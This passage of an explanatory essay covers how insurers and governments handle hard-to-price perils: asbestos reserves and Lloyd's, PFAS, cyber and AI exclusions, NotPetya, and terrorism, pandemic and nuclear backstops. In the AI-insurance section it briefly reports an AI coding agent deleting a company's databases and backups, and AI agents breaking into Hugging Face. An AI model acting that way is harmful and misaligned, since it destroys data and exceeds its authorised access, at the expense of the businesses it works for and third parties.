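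In 1979, an actuary who knew the exact number of future victims would still have faced this range. The *Keene* rule also increased the total that insurers could owe, because a manufacturer with thousands of claimants could claim up to the limit of every policy it had bought since the first claimant started work.

By 2001, according to Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001), the main manufacturers were going bankrupt at a growing rate and claimants' lawyers were turning to peripheral defendants, including firms that had sold, installed or merely used products containing asbestos. Some policyholders had already used up their cover for harm from products, which usually had a yearly cap. They tried to reclassify old claims as arising from their operations, such as installing insulation, for which many policies had no such cap.

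### The losses at Lloyd's

At Lloyd's the shortfall reached private individuals, because the investors behind its syndicates, called Names, had unlimited personal liability. A syndicate normally kept each year's accounts open for three years, then closed them by paying the members of a later year to take over all remaining claims. That payment was in effect the reserve. If it was too small, the later members had to cover the difference, so somebody who joined in 1980 could owe money on a policy from 1950.

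By the early 1990s, claims for asbestos, pollution and other health hazards threatened thousands of Names with ruin. Lloyd's offered a settlement in 1996, and about 90% of some 34,000 Names accepted it. A new company, Equitas, reinsured nearly all the market's business from 1992 and earlier. According to FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998), Lloyd's wanted to end the litigation across the market and "draw a line" under the old losses.

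The Names were protected only as long as Equitas had money, because reinsurance left them legally responsible for the original policies. Equitas confirmed in Insurance Post's *Equitas gives Names asbestos warning* that continuing asbestos claims could still make it insolvent. National Indemnity, a reinsurer in the Berkshire Hathaway group, later took on the liabilities in a deal whose first phase closed in March 2007. According to Equitas, a High Court transfer ended the Names' liability under British law on 30 June 2009, almost thirteen years after the settlement.

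### Estimates that kept rising

AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, publishes estimates of what asbestos will eventually cost American insurers after reinsurance. Insurance Journal reported the first two figures below and the latest increase. *AM Best*, an undated news item from Insurance Insider, reported the rise from $75 billion to $85 billion.

| Date of estimate | Ultimate net asbestos losses | Increase |
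|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $40 billion | |
| May 2001 | $65 billion | 63% |
| Between 2001 and 2016 | $75 billion | 15% |
| Between 2001 and 2016 | $85 billion | 13% |
| November 2016 | $100 billion | 18% |

AM Best's *Best's Special Report* of December 2025, the latest edition, kept the asbestos estimate at $100 billion. All four revisions were upward, even though AM Best made its first estimate 24 years after *Borel*, when insurers had plenty of claims to study. By contrast, its estimate for environmental pollution fell from $56 billion in 2001 to $42 billion in 2016, and has since risen to $46 billion.

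Through payments and reserves, insurers had funded 96% of their estimated asbestos and pollution losses by the end of 2023, up from 33% in 1994, according to AM Best figures cited by Sochurek (2025) of the insurance consultancy KCIC. AM Best put the share at 97% a year later. But the share can fall without any change in funding, because it depends on the estimate of total losses. In 2016 asbestos funding had reached nearly $85 billion, almost all of the previous estimate. AM Best then raised the estimate by $15 billion, which reduced the funded share to about 85%.

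The $100 billion estimate of asbestos losses could soon have to rise again. At the end of 2024, insurers had paid or reserved about $3 billion less than that, and they were adding $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, they will reach the estimate around the end of 2026, and any further losses will require a higher one.

### The rise in 2024

That $1.5 billion is the year's incurred loss, meaning payments plus any change in reserves. The workers' exposure under these policies ended long ago, so the incurred loss would be zero if earlier reserves had been right, and the whole amount corrects past estimates. About a dozen large insurers drove the increase from 2023, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025), which also gives AM Best's figure for payments. Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking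 Reserves* (2025) reports that S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data firm, measured a smaller rise.

| Net asbestos figures for 2024 | AM Best | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Incurred losses | $1.5 billion | $1.27 billion |
| Change from 2023 | +37.3% | +29% |
| Payments | $1.8 billion | $1.49 billion |
| Reserves at year end | $14.5 billion | $12.37 billion |

Neither firm explains the gap. Both start from the annual statements that insurers file with regulators, but AM Best adds its own data. Its three dollar figures are 17% to 21% higher than S&P's, so it probably counts more insurers or more of their liabilities. The gap varies, since AM Best's implied figure for 2023 was only about 11% above S&P's. The firms also disagree about the trend. AM Best called the 2024 loss the highest in five years, whereas S&P Global (2021) had reported a larger one, $1.38 billion, for 2020.

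### Compared with a load of a few percent

A 5% load for events not in data, the top of the indicative range, would have added $2 billion to AM Best's 1997 estimate. That estimate has since risen by $60 billion.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the load is only an average. A 5% load would have been right if there had been about a 1 in 30 chance of a 150% rise and no chance of any other change. In 1997, a year after the Lloyd's settlement, those odds would have been hard to defend for asbestos, though they might have been reasonable for an insurer's reserves as a whole. The 2024 figures are a more direct test. AM Best's *Best's Special Report* (2024) put asbestos reserves at $14.8 billion at the end of 2023, half a century after *Borel*, and within twelve months they proved about 10% too small.

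### What insurers could have known

Liability underwriters in the 1950s did not include asbestos disease among the risks they priced, although much of the information they needed had already been published.

| What an underwriter needed to know | When evidence existed | Kind of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust harms factory workers | Suspected by 1918, accepted by the mid-1930s | Known, and liability insurers did not act |
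| Insulation workers are at high risk too | First American cases in 1934, clear survey in 1965 | Underappreciated |
| Manufacturers must compensate these workers | 1973, though American lawyers had restated the rules on dangerous products in 1964 | Unknown when insurers sold most of the policies |
| One illness can draw on decades of policies | 1980 to 1981 | Unknown |
| Claimants will pursue firms that never made insulation | Clear by 2001 | Underappreciated |

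An insurer that believed the doctors in 1940 could not have calculated a fair premium, because the cost depended on court rulings forty years away. But the medical evidence was enough for it to exclude lung disease caused by dust and so avoid the loss, since an exclusion only has to name the hazard.

An underwriter could fairly say of 1918, with 13 deaths on record, that medical journals describe many suspected hazards and that an insurer who excluded them all would sell nothing. That defence is much weaker for the years after 1938, when the US Public Health Service had documented a significant risk in asbestos textile factories.

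### What insurers changed

Claims-made policies are the most direct remedy for late claims. They pay for claims that arrive during the policy year, usually only if the injury happened after an agreed start date. An insurer that sold such a policy in 1955 would have owed nothing on a claim made in 1985, and an insurer that saw the first lawsuits could have raised its price or withdrawn at the next renewal. The customer then risks having no cover just when claims begin. These policies are now common in professional liability, but most American businesses still buy general liability on an occurrence basis.

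Insurers also rewrote the occurrence policy. In the mid-1980s they added a yearly cap on total claims from a firm's operations to the standard American form, alongside the cap on products claims. This closed the gap that asbestos policyholders had tried to use. Insurers also added the "absolute pollution exclusion". Earlier wording had excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental", and some courts had ruled that years of gradual leakage could qualify. Insurers added separate exclusions for asbestos.

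None of this changed policies already sold. Sochurek cites the failures of Bedivere Insurance in 2021 and Arrowood in 2023 as reminders that old asbestos and pollution claims can still make insurers insolvent, decades after the industry restricted the cover.

For those old policies, actuaries largely replaced claims triangles with exposure-based reserving, which estimates the cost separately for each company the insurer covered. A simplified calculation for one defendant might run as follows.

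1. Forecasts of disease and past lawsuits suggest 1,000 more claims against the company.
2. Courts dismiss 40% of them, which leaves 600.
3. Each costs $100,000 on average, or $60 million in all.
4. The insurer covered 5 of the 20 relevant years, so its share is $15 million.
5. Only $12 million remains under its policy limits, so it reserves $12 million.

This method lets an actuary calculate how a particular change would affect the reserve. If a court decided that the yearly cap did not apply, the reserve would rise to $15 million. Stern and Wang (2026), in *Snapshot Of Recent Trends In Asbestos Litigation 2026 Update*, found from company accounts that the average payment per resolved claim fell by 29% in 2025, after seven years without a decline. In the example, a fall of that size in the cost per claim would cut the reserve to $10.65 million. Stern and Wang also found that new cases of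 mesothelioma rose by 7% in 2023, so it would be rash to assume that the lower cost means the problem is ending.

Even companies that insurers have tracked for years can cost more than expected. Woleben and Zawacki (2026) report that the main subsidiary of CNA, a large American insurer, paid more than it had forecast on known asbestos and pollution accounts in 2025. The method also includes nothing for companies that nobody has sued yet. The insurer has to add a separate sum for these future defendants and estimate its size from how often new ones have appeared.

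A common quick check on reserves is to divide them by yearly payments. In 2016 AM Best calculated that asbestos reserves would last about eight years if insurers did not add to them. In December 2025 it gave the same period for asbestos and pollution reserves together. Insurers had kept adding to their reserves as they paid claims, so the ratio reflected how quickly they were spending the reserves but was a poor guide to how much they would eventually owe.

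Many large insurers now also have emerging-risk teams to identify hazards like asbestos early. Their usefulness depends on what underwriters do with their warnings. In 1918, life insurers already suspected that asbestos was harmful, but the industry had no way to turn that suspicion into changes in liability policies.

### PFAS

Insurers now face a similar test with PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. The US Environmental Protection Agency has classed two of them, PFOS and PFOA, as hazardous substances under the federal clean-up law. AM Best considered this significant because business leaders and regulators had discussed the dangers for years without formal action.

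PFAS claims raise the same questions about dates as asbestos did, since contamination and exposure can last for decades. A manufacturer can look for occurrence policies from before the mid-1980s, which lack the absolute pollution exclusion. It can argue under later policies that harm from a product that worked as intended is not pollution. Claims-made cover and yearly caps limit what an insurer can lose on newer policies, however courts rule.

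Insurers have named PFAS as a hazard much earlier in its legal history than they did asbestos, but they have not agreed on what it will cost. Sochurek noted that AM Best had left its pollution estimate unchanged despite PFAS, and wondered whether the 2024 accounts would change it. The estimate is still $46 billion. If PFAS claims grow as asbestos claims did, much of the cost will fall on old occurrence policies, whose premiums insurers can no longer raise.

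## Excluding or capping a peril that cannot be priced: cyber and AI

An insurer cannot add an exclusion to a policy it has already sold, so it has to decide beforehand how much it is willing to lose. It can exclude a cause of loss or cap what it will pay, and it can do either without knowing how likely the loss is. Insurers excluded or capped losses from cyber-attacks after 2017, and many are now doing the same with AI.

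### Cover given by silence

A policy gives silent cover for a peril when its wording does not mention the peril but its general terms cover the loss. An all-risk property policy, for example, pays for damage from any cause it does not exclude, including causes nobody had thought of when the insurer set the price. The customer benefits, but the insurer has charged nothing for this cover. Liability policies of the 1950s gave silent cover for asbestos disease.

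An insurer finds its silent cover by testing the wording of all its policies against imagined losses. For example, if criminals fake a video call from a finance director and an employee sends them money, the claim might fall under a crime policy or a cyber policy. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, ran a similar exercise on public information, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In the 461 pairs they could classify, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7%, excluded it in 19.7% and were silent in 27.5%. The first figure is an upper limit, because a promise on a product page counted as cover whether or not the contract matched it.

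The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, estimates that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). This is much higher than Leung and colleagues' figure, but the two measure different things, since Leung and colleagues gave a small specialist product the same weight as a standard policy that thousands of businesses buy. AIUC benefits if insurers worry about silent cover, and some people in the industry called its warnings overblown.

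The insurer then estimates how many policies one event could trigger. It needs to know which customers rely on the same software or AI model, and it adds up the limits of every policy it might have to pay out on, including multiple policies held by the same customer. Finally, it decides whether to explicitly cover the risk and charge for it, cap the cover, or exclude the risk. A cap on the total payment protects better against unknown hazards than an exclusion, which works only against a cause that somebody has named.

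### Ten thousand claims from one failure

Suppose an insurer insures 10,000 businesses against mistakes by their AI systems. Each business has a 1% chance of making a $40,000 claim during the year, so the insurer expects 100 claims costing $4 million in total.

If the claims are independent, the total will hardly vary, and the insurer can pay every claim in 199 years out of 200 with about $5 million. If it sells more policies and reaches 40,000 customers, the extra money it needs beyond expected claims falls from about a quarter of those claims to about an eighth.

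Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that the model fails for everyone at once. The expected cost is still $4 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $400 million in the other. It needs $400 million to meet the same standard, about 80 times as much as before. Adding customers who use that model only increases the possible loss.

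The insurer's choice of wording determines who pays if the shared model fails.

| Wording | Insurer pays | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $400 million | Nothing |
| Limit of $100 million for any one event | $100 million | $300 million |
| AI limit of $4,000 per customer | $40 million | $360 million |
| No cover for a failure that hits many customers | Nothing | $400 million |
| No cover for AI losses | Nothing | $400 million |

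The loss is $400 million in every row because an exclusion protects the insurer without making the model safer. The choice between the two exclusions matters in ordinary years, when a business whose own chatbot makes a costly mistake would be covered under the narrower one but not the broader one.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In 2017 malware called NotPetya entered the network of the drug company Merck through accounting software. It infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2023). Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance.

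Merck sued more than 30 insurers in 2018 after they refused to pay, citing a policy exclusion for "hostile/warlike action" because the attack was widely blamed on the Russian military. The case shows how silent cover can end in court, although the policies left more doubt about whether the attacker's identity affected cover than about whether computer damage was covered. Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, describes the policies as expressly covering cyber losses.

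A trial court ruled for Merck, and in May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court agreed that the war exclusion did not apply to the NotPetya attack. Eight insurers were still contesting $699 million of the claim by then (Sams, 2023). The judges held that the exclusion required military action, and they declined to read the word "hostile" as covering an attack on a company that was not a party to a war (Carrier Management, 2023). The insurers appealed to the state's Supreme Court, where trade groups including the National Association of Manufacturers filed a brief later that year.

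The insurers had identified hostile governments as a hazard and excluded the damage they might cause. But they had not anticipated that a government might damage a drug company through accounting software, so their exclusion, written with armies in mind, did not protect them.

### Lloyd's rules on cyber cover

After NotPetya, Lloyd's moved to end silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes cyber losses. Leung and colleagues report that it required property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered or excluded these losses. This dealt with cyber losses hidden in other policies, but insurers that openly covered cyber-attacks could still face claims from many customers after a single attack.

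Lloyd's addressed that in August 2022. From 31 March 2023, standalone cyber policies in its market had to exclude state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the exclusion only has to remove losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. A policy could therefore still cover a government's theft of one company's files.

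Lloyd's justified the exclusion by warning that malicious code can spread easily through systems on which whole societies depend, and that losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *State backed Cyber Attacks*, 2022). Limiting the exclusion to attacks that cripple a state is a reasonable way to remove the largest losses and keep the rest insurable. It can still lead to disputes, because an insurer has to show who was behind an attack and how badly it affected the state.

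Lloyd's updated the requirement in May 2024 with *State backed cyber attack wordings*. Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the original requirement. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that insurers now widely exclude state-backed attacks.

### AI exclusions in 2026

American insurers have begun to treat AI similarly. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording that most American business insurers rely on. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of them.

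| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

All three depend on the phrase "arising out of". The National Law Review notes that an insurer can invoke it even if AI was not the only cause of an injury, so the parties may argue over how closely AI was connected to the harm.

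Some insurers have sought broader exclusions of their own. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would probably include a bank's fraud filter. Leung and colleagues judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of their 55 threats and the ISO wording excluded three, although they expect insurers to apply the ISO forms more widely than that.

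Florida, Connecticut and Maryland have approved the most requests for AI exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and the first exclusions took effect in January. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That is about 48 per state, but far fewer than 2,369 insurers were involved, because a single group can file several forms in each state. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups and adds that not all of them have put their exclusions into use. Because a filing only shows that an insurer wants the option to exclude AI, the number of customers who have lost cover will be clear only from renewed policies.

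### Cyber insurers affirm the cover and limit it

Leading cyber insurers have instead added cover for AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes add-ons that cover a security failure caused by AI like any other, and that pay when a deepfake tricks an employee into transferring money. The limits are often low, and a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once, so buyers may be least protected in the worst case.

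An insurer that explicitly covers AI can still leave gaps, because cyber policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the databases and backups of the company PocketOS. The agent used valid credentials and nobody had broken in, so an ordinary cyber policy might not pay.

The position is different for a business attacked by somebody else's agent. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Stewarts considered how insurance would apply to such an attack. The victim's cyber policy would typically cover unauthorised access by a person or a program. The company that ran the agent would find it harder to claim, because its cyber policy might not cover harm to others and its professional liability policy would generally require somebody to allege a wrongful act.

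Specialist AI policies fill some of these gaps but have limits. Bloomberg Law found some that cover only a model the customer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most large language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain the models' outputs.

### How broad should an exclusion be?

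The correlation of losses is the strongest reason for insurers to limit AI cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He doubts that it could price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. The 10,000 claims of $40,000 in the earlier example also total $400 million, so a large insurer might survive them. At $4 million each, they would total $40 billion. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the accumulated loss from such a failure.

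This is a good argument for excluding failures that hit many policyholders at once, but it does not justify excluding one company's faulty chatbot. Several insurers already sell cover for losses from false AI outputs, and these losses are often independent enough to price.

Brokers object that broad AI exclusions would also remove cover for familiar risks. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that in many losses nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes. For example, if software marks a wall as sound and a surveyor then misses a crack, an insurer whose professional liability policy has an absolute AI exclusion could refuse a claim that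 it would have paid a few years ago. Causes are hard to separate in such cases, although Marsh also has a commercial reason to want more insurance, because it earns money by arranging it.

Allen (2026) is more concerned about the wider economy. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written in September for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he argues that insurers' retreat threatens to slow the adoption of AI and proposes four policies to build a market for AI cover. Insurers have had the ISO forms for less than a year, so it is too early to measure any effect on adoption.

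Doyle also noted that there have been very few claims so far. Insurers learned from asbestos that this is weak reassurance. They still sell most general liability cover on an occurrence basis, which covers harm during the policy period even if the claim comes years later. An insurer that waits for evidence may therefore have already sold decades of cover. That supports early limits on general liability. The case is weaker for directors' and professional policies, to which Berkley's absolute exclusion applies, because these are usually claims-made and an insurer can change the terms at the next renewal.

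### Who bears the excluded loss

A company without AI cover has to pay for any harm it causes itself, and if it cannot, the people harmed go without compensation. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, or 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

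Exclusions can also reduce what outsiders learn about the hazard. Insurers that sell AI cover often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate, which gives an independent check on the system. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has little reason to pay for such tests. Some people in the industry want the American government to provide a backstop, which would move part of the largest losses from AI companies and their victims to taxpayers.

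## When the state takes over a peril: terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents

Before 2001, American business insurance usually covered terrorism without charging for it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, paid about two-thirds of that and then largely stopped covering terrorism. Insurers followed, and most state regulators let them exclude it, as Webel recounts in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022).

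Lenders often require insurance, so Congress feared that construction would stall without it. In November 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Webel calls the evidence that a lack of coverage harmed the economy largely anecdotal.

### The layers of the American scheme

The act makes insurers offer businesses terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. In return, the government shares large losses and charges insurers nothing in advance. Customers can decline the cover, and the act does not set its price.

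| Layer | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury Secretary must certify an act of terrorism, which must have caused at least $5 million of losses |
| Trigger | The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year |
| Shared layer | Above the deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
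| Cap | Once the year's losses reach $100 billion, the government pays no more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on business insurance |

The deductible grows with an insurer's premiums, so even a large insurer has a reason not to cover too many buildings in one district. Customers bear any losses above the cap.

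### A $50 billion attack

Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $50 billion of insured losses. Assume that the insurers involved together earned $100 billion of eligible premiums in 2025, a little under a third of the national total of $327 billion, and that each loses more than its deductible.

1. The Secretary certifies the attack, and the losses easily exceed the $200 million trigger.
2. The insurers pay their combined deductible of $20 billion, which is 20% of $100 billion.
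3. Of the remaining $30 billion, the Treasury pays $24 billion and the insurers pay $6 billion.
4. The insurers have now paid $26 billion in all, and the Treasury works out how much it must recover.

The last step depends on a figure called the industry retention amount, which is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) puts it at $58.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) gives the formula for the mandatory surcharge:

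Surcharge = 140% × (the smaller of the retention amount and the total loss − what insurers paid)

Here that is 1.4 × ($50 billion − $26 billion), or $33.6 billion. The Treasury would collect $9.6 billion more than it paid out, before interest. It would have to finish collecting by 30 September 2029. Over three years, the surcharge would add about 3.4% to eligible premiums. Businesses that had declined terrorism cover would also pay it.

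The Treasury's share depends heavily on the assumed deductible. If the same loss fell on insurers with $200 billion of premiums, their deductible would be $40 billion and the Treasury would pay $8 billion. If the loss were spread so evenly that no insurer's share exceeded its deductible, the Treasury would pay nothing. An attack on one city would probably hit some insurers much harder than others, so Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, expects federal payments to begin when total losses are still well below the sum of all insurers' deductibles.

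Keeping the $20 billion deductible, losses of other sizes would divide as follows.

| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays at first | Customers bear | Mandatory surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $26 billion | $24 billion | Nothing | $33.6 billion |
| $90 billion | $34 billion | $56 billion | Nothing | $34.5 billion |
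| $150 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $50 billion | $31.7 billion |

For a $50 billion loss, the government is in effect lending money to the insurance industry and charging for the loan. For a $90 billion loss, it would lose $21.5 billion unless the Secretary chose to collect more through a further surcharge, which the act limits to 3%.

GAO, Congress's auditor, found that changing the retention amount would affect federal exposure more than changing the deductible or the government's share. In the example, cutting the government's share from 80% to 70% would reduce its first payment from $24 billion to $21 billion, but the government would recover either sum in full. If the retention amount were still $37.5 billion, as in 2019, the mandatory surcharge would raise only $16.1 billion, leaving the Treasury $7.9 billion short.

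### Judging a scheme that has never paid

No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack under the act. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 did not cause enough losses under eligible policies to qualify. The scheme has cost taxpayers almost nothing because it has never had to pay out, so the low cost that supporters point to is weak evidence in its favor.

When Congress let the act expire for 12 days at the start of 2015, terrorism exclusions that insurers had written in case it lapsed took effect. This offers some evidence of what would happen without the act. However, Webel notes that about a third of the terrorism cover sold within broader policies has no separate charge, which suggests that insurers see little risk for many customers.

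Congress has gradually moved more of the risk to insurers. It raised the deductible from 7% of premiums to 20% and cut the government's share from 90% to 80%. It has never changed the $100 billion cap, which would be nearly $180 billion if it had kept pace with inflation since 2002.

The act is due to expire at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and its bill would raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September without a recorded vote. The two chambers still have to agree on one text (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Insurers want a law by the end of 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run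 past the expiry date.

### Pool Re collects first

Britain created its terrorism backstop nine years before the United States did. In April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, and reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover. In 1993 the government and the industry set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers.

Pool Re's member insurers charge customers for terrorism cover and pass premiums to it. After an attack, each member pays a set amount itself and Pool Re pays the rest from its fund. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee.

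By the early 2020s Pool Re's fund held roughly £7 billion. If an attack had left it owing £10 billion, it would have spent the fund and borrowed the remaining £3 billion. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, mostly for bombings in the 1990s, and has never needed to borrow.

American insurers earned about $64.1 billion from terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, but the scheme has no fund of its own. Premiums that insurers did not spend or distribute became part of their general capital, which also has to pay for hurricanes and wildfires. An earmarked fund like Pool Re's is safer from such claims, and Pool Re can charge more for buildings in central London than in a quiet town. The American surcharge falls on careful and careless businesses alike, but because it comes after the loss, nobody has to guess in advance how large a fund should be.

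A scheme funded in advance still has to define the peril it covers. Pool Re originally covered only fire and explosion. After the attacks of 2001, it extended its cover to other kinds of damage, including chemical and nuclear contamination. In June 2017 attackers killed eight people around London Bridge and Borough Market. Police cordons kept nearby businesses closed for days, but many could not claim because their buildings were undamaged. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re cover losses without property damage.

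### Covid-19 and business-interruption cover

Business-interruption insurance replaces the income a firm loses when it cannot trade. It usually requires physical damage, such as from a fire, but some policies also cover closures caused by nearby disease or ordered by a public authority. When governments closed businesses in 2020, thousands of firms claimed and many insurers refused to pay.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took 21 sample policy wordings to court to settle quickly whether they covered losses from the Covid-19 lockdown. Some covered losses from disease within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that these were meant for local outbreaks, and that a national lockdown would have closed the business even if nobody nearby had been ill. In January 2021 the Supreme Court largely sided with policyholders, so insurers that had priced this cover for local outbreaks had to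 pay for losses from a national one. The court reasoned that the government had responded to all the cases in the country, so each case was an equal cause of the lockdown.

American insurers won most of the lawsuits over pandemic claims. Many had added a virus exclusion to their property policies after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and most courts held that a virus did not cause the physical loss or damage that the policies required.

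### Why pandemics resist pooling

A pandemic can close most businesses at once, so few insurance customers are left to pay for the others' losses. In spring 2020 the main American trade association for property insurers estimated that closures were costing small businesses more than $200 billion a month. The industry's entire surplus, which also backed every other kind of property and liability policy, was about $800 billion, so four months of those losses would have used it up.

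Reinsurers normally spread the cost of regional disasters around the world, so that premiums from Japan help to pay for a hurricane in Florida. That doesn't work when a disaster such as a pandemic hits Japan and Florida at once. Insurers would also struggle to spread the cost over time, because the disaster might come before they had collected enough premiums. If a pandemic cost $600 billion and happened once every 50 years on average, the fair premium would be $12 billion a year. If it arrived in the tenth year, insurers would have collected only $120 billion, before interest. A government can borrow the difference and repay it over decades, which private insurers could not do on that scale.

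Government orders also partly determine the size of the loss. An insurer can model how a virus spreads, but it would have to predict when ministers would close restaurants and for how long. A government might hesitate to order closures if it had promised to pay for them, or might order them too freely if insurers were paying.

### Pandemic backstops

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which was modelled on the terrorism scheme and would have covered future pandemics. The government would have paid 95% of losses above a deductible of 5% of premiums, once industry losses exceeded $250 million, up to a total of $750 billion a year. Insurers could choose whether to take part. If participating insurers with $100 billion of premiums had faced a $600 billion loss, they would have paid a $5 billion deductible and 5% of the other $595 billion, or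 nearly $35 billion in all. The government would have paid the other $565 billion or so.

The main insurance trade groups opposed the bill because they considered pandemics uninsurable even with that help. They proposed that businesses buy protection directly from the government, with insurers only handling the sales. Congress passed neither plan.

Britain chose narrow, temporary schemes for activities that could not continue without cover.

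| Scheme | Period | Government's commitment | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade credit | April 2020 to June 2021 | Up to £10 billion | Suppliers' losses when business customers failed to pay |
| Film and television production | 2020 to 2022 | £500 million | Delays and abandoned productions caused by Covid-19 |
| Live events | September 2021 to September 2022 | About £750 million | Events that new Covid-19 restrictions made illegal |

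The trade credit scheme started early enough to keep insurers from cancelling cover across whole industries. Few organisers used the live events scheme, which opened two months after England had lifted most restrictions and did not pay if performers fell ill or too few people bought tickets.

### Nuclear cover before the first accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, the year the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. Private insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover for each plant, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the government promised another $500 million.

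The plant operators have since replaced most of that promise with a layer of cover they pay for themselves. Each large plant must buy $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The country has around 95 reactors, so the two layers together provide about $16 billion. Operators don't have to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

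At Three Mile Island in 1979, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area. The Reactor Safety Study had not included the accident's sequence of events in its estimate. The insurance still applied because the act covers harm from nuclear material, with few exceptions, and does not list the ways a reactor might release it. A backstop defined by the type of harm, rather than its cause, can therefore cover accidents that happen in ways nobody foresaw.

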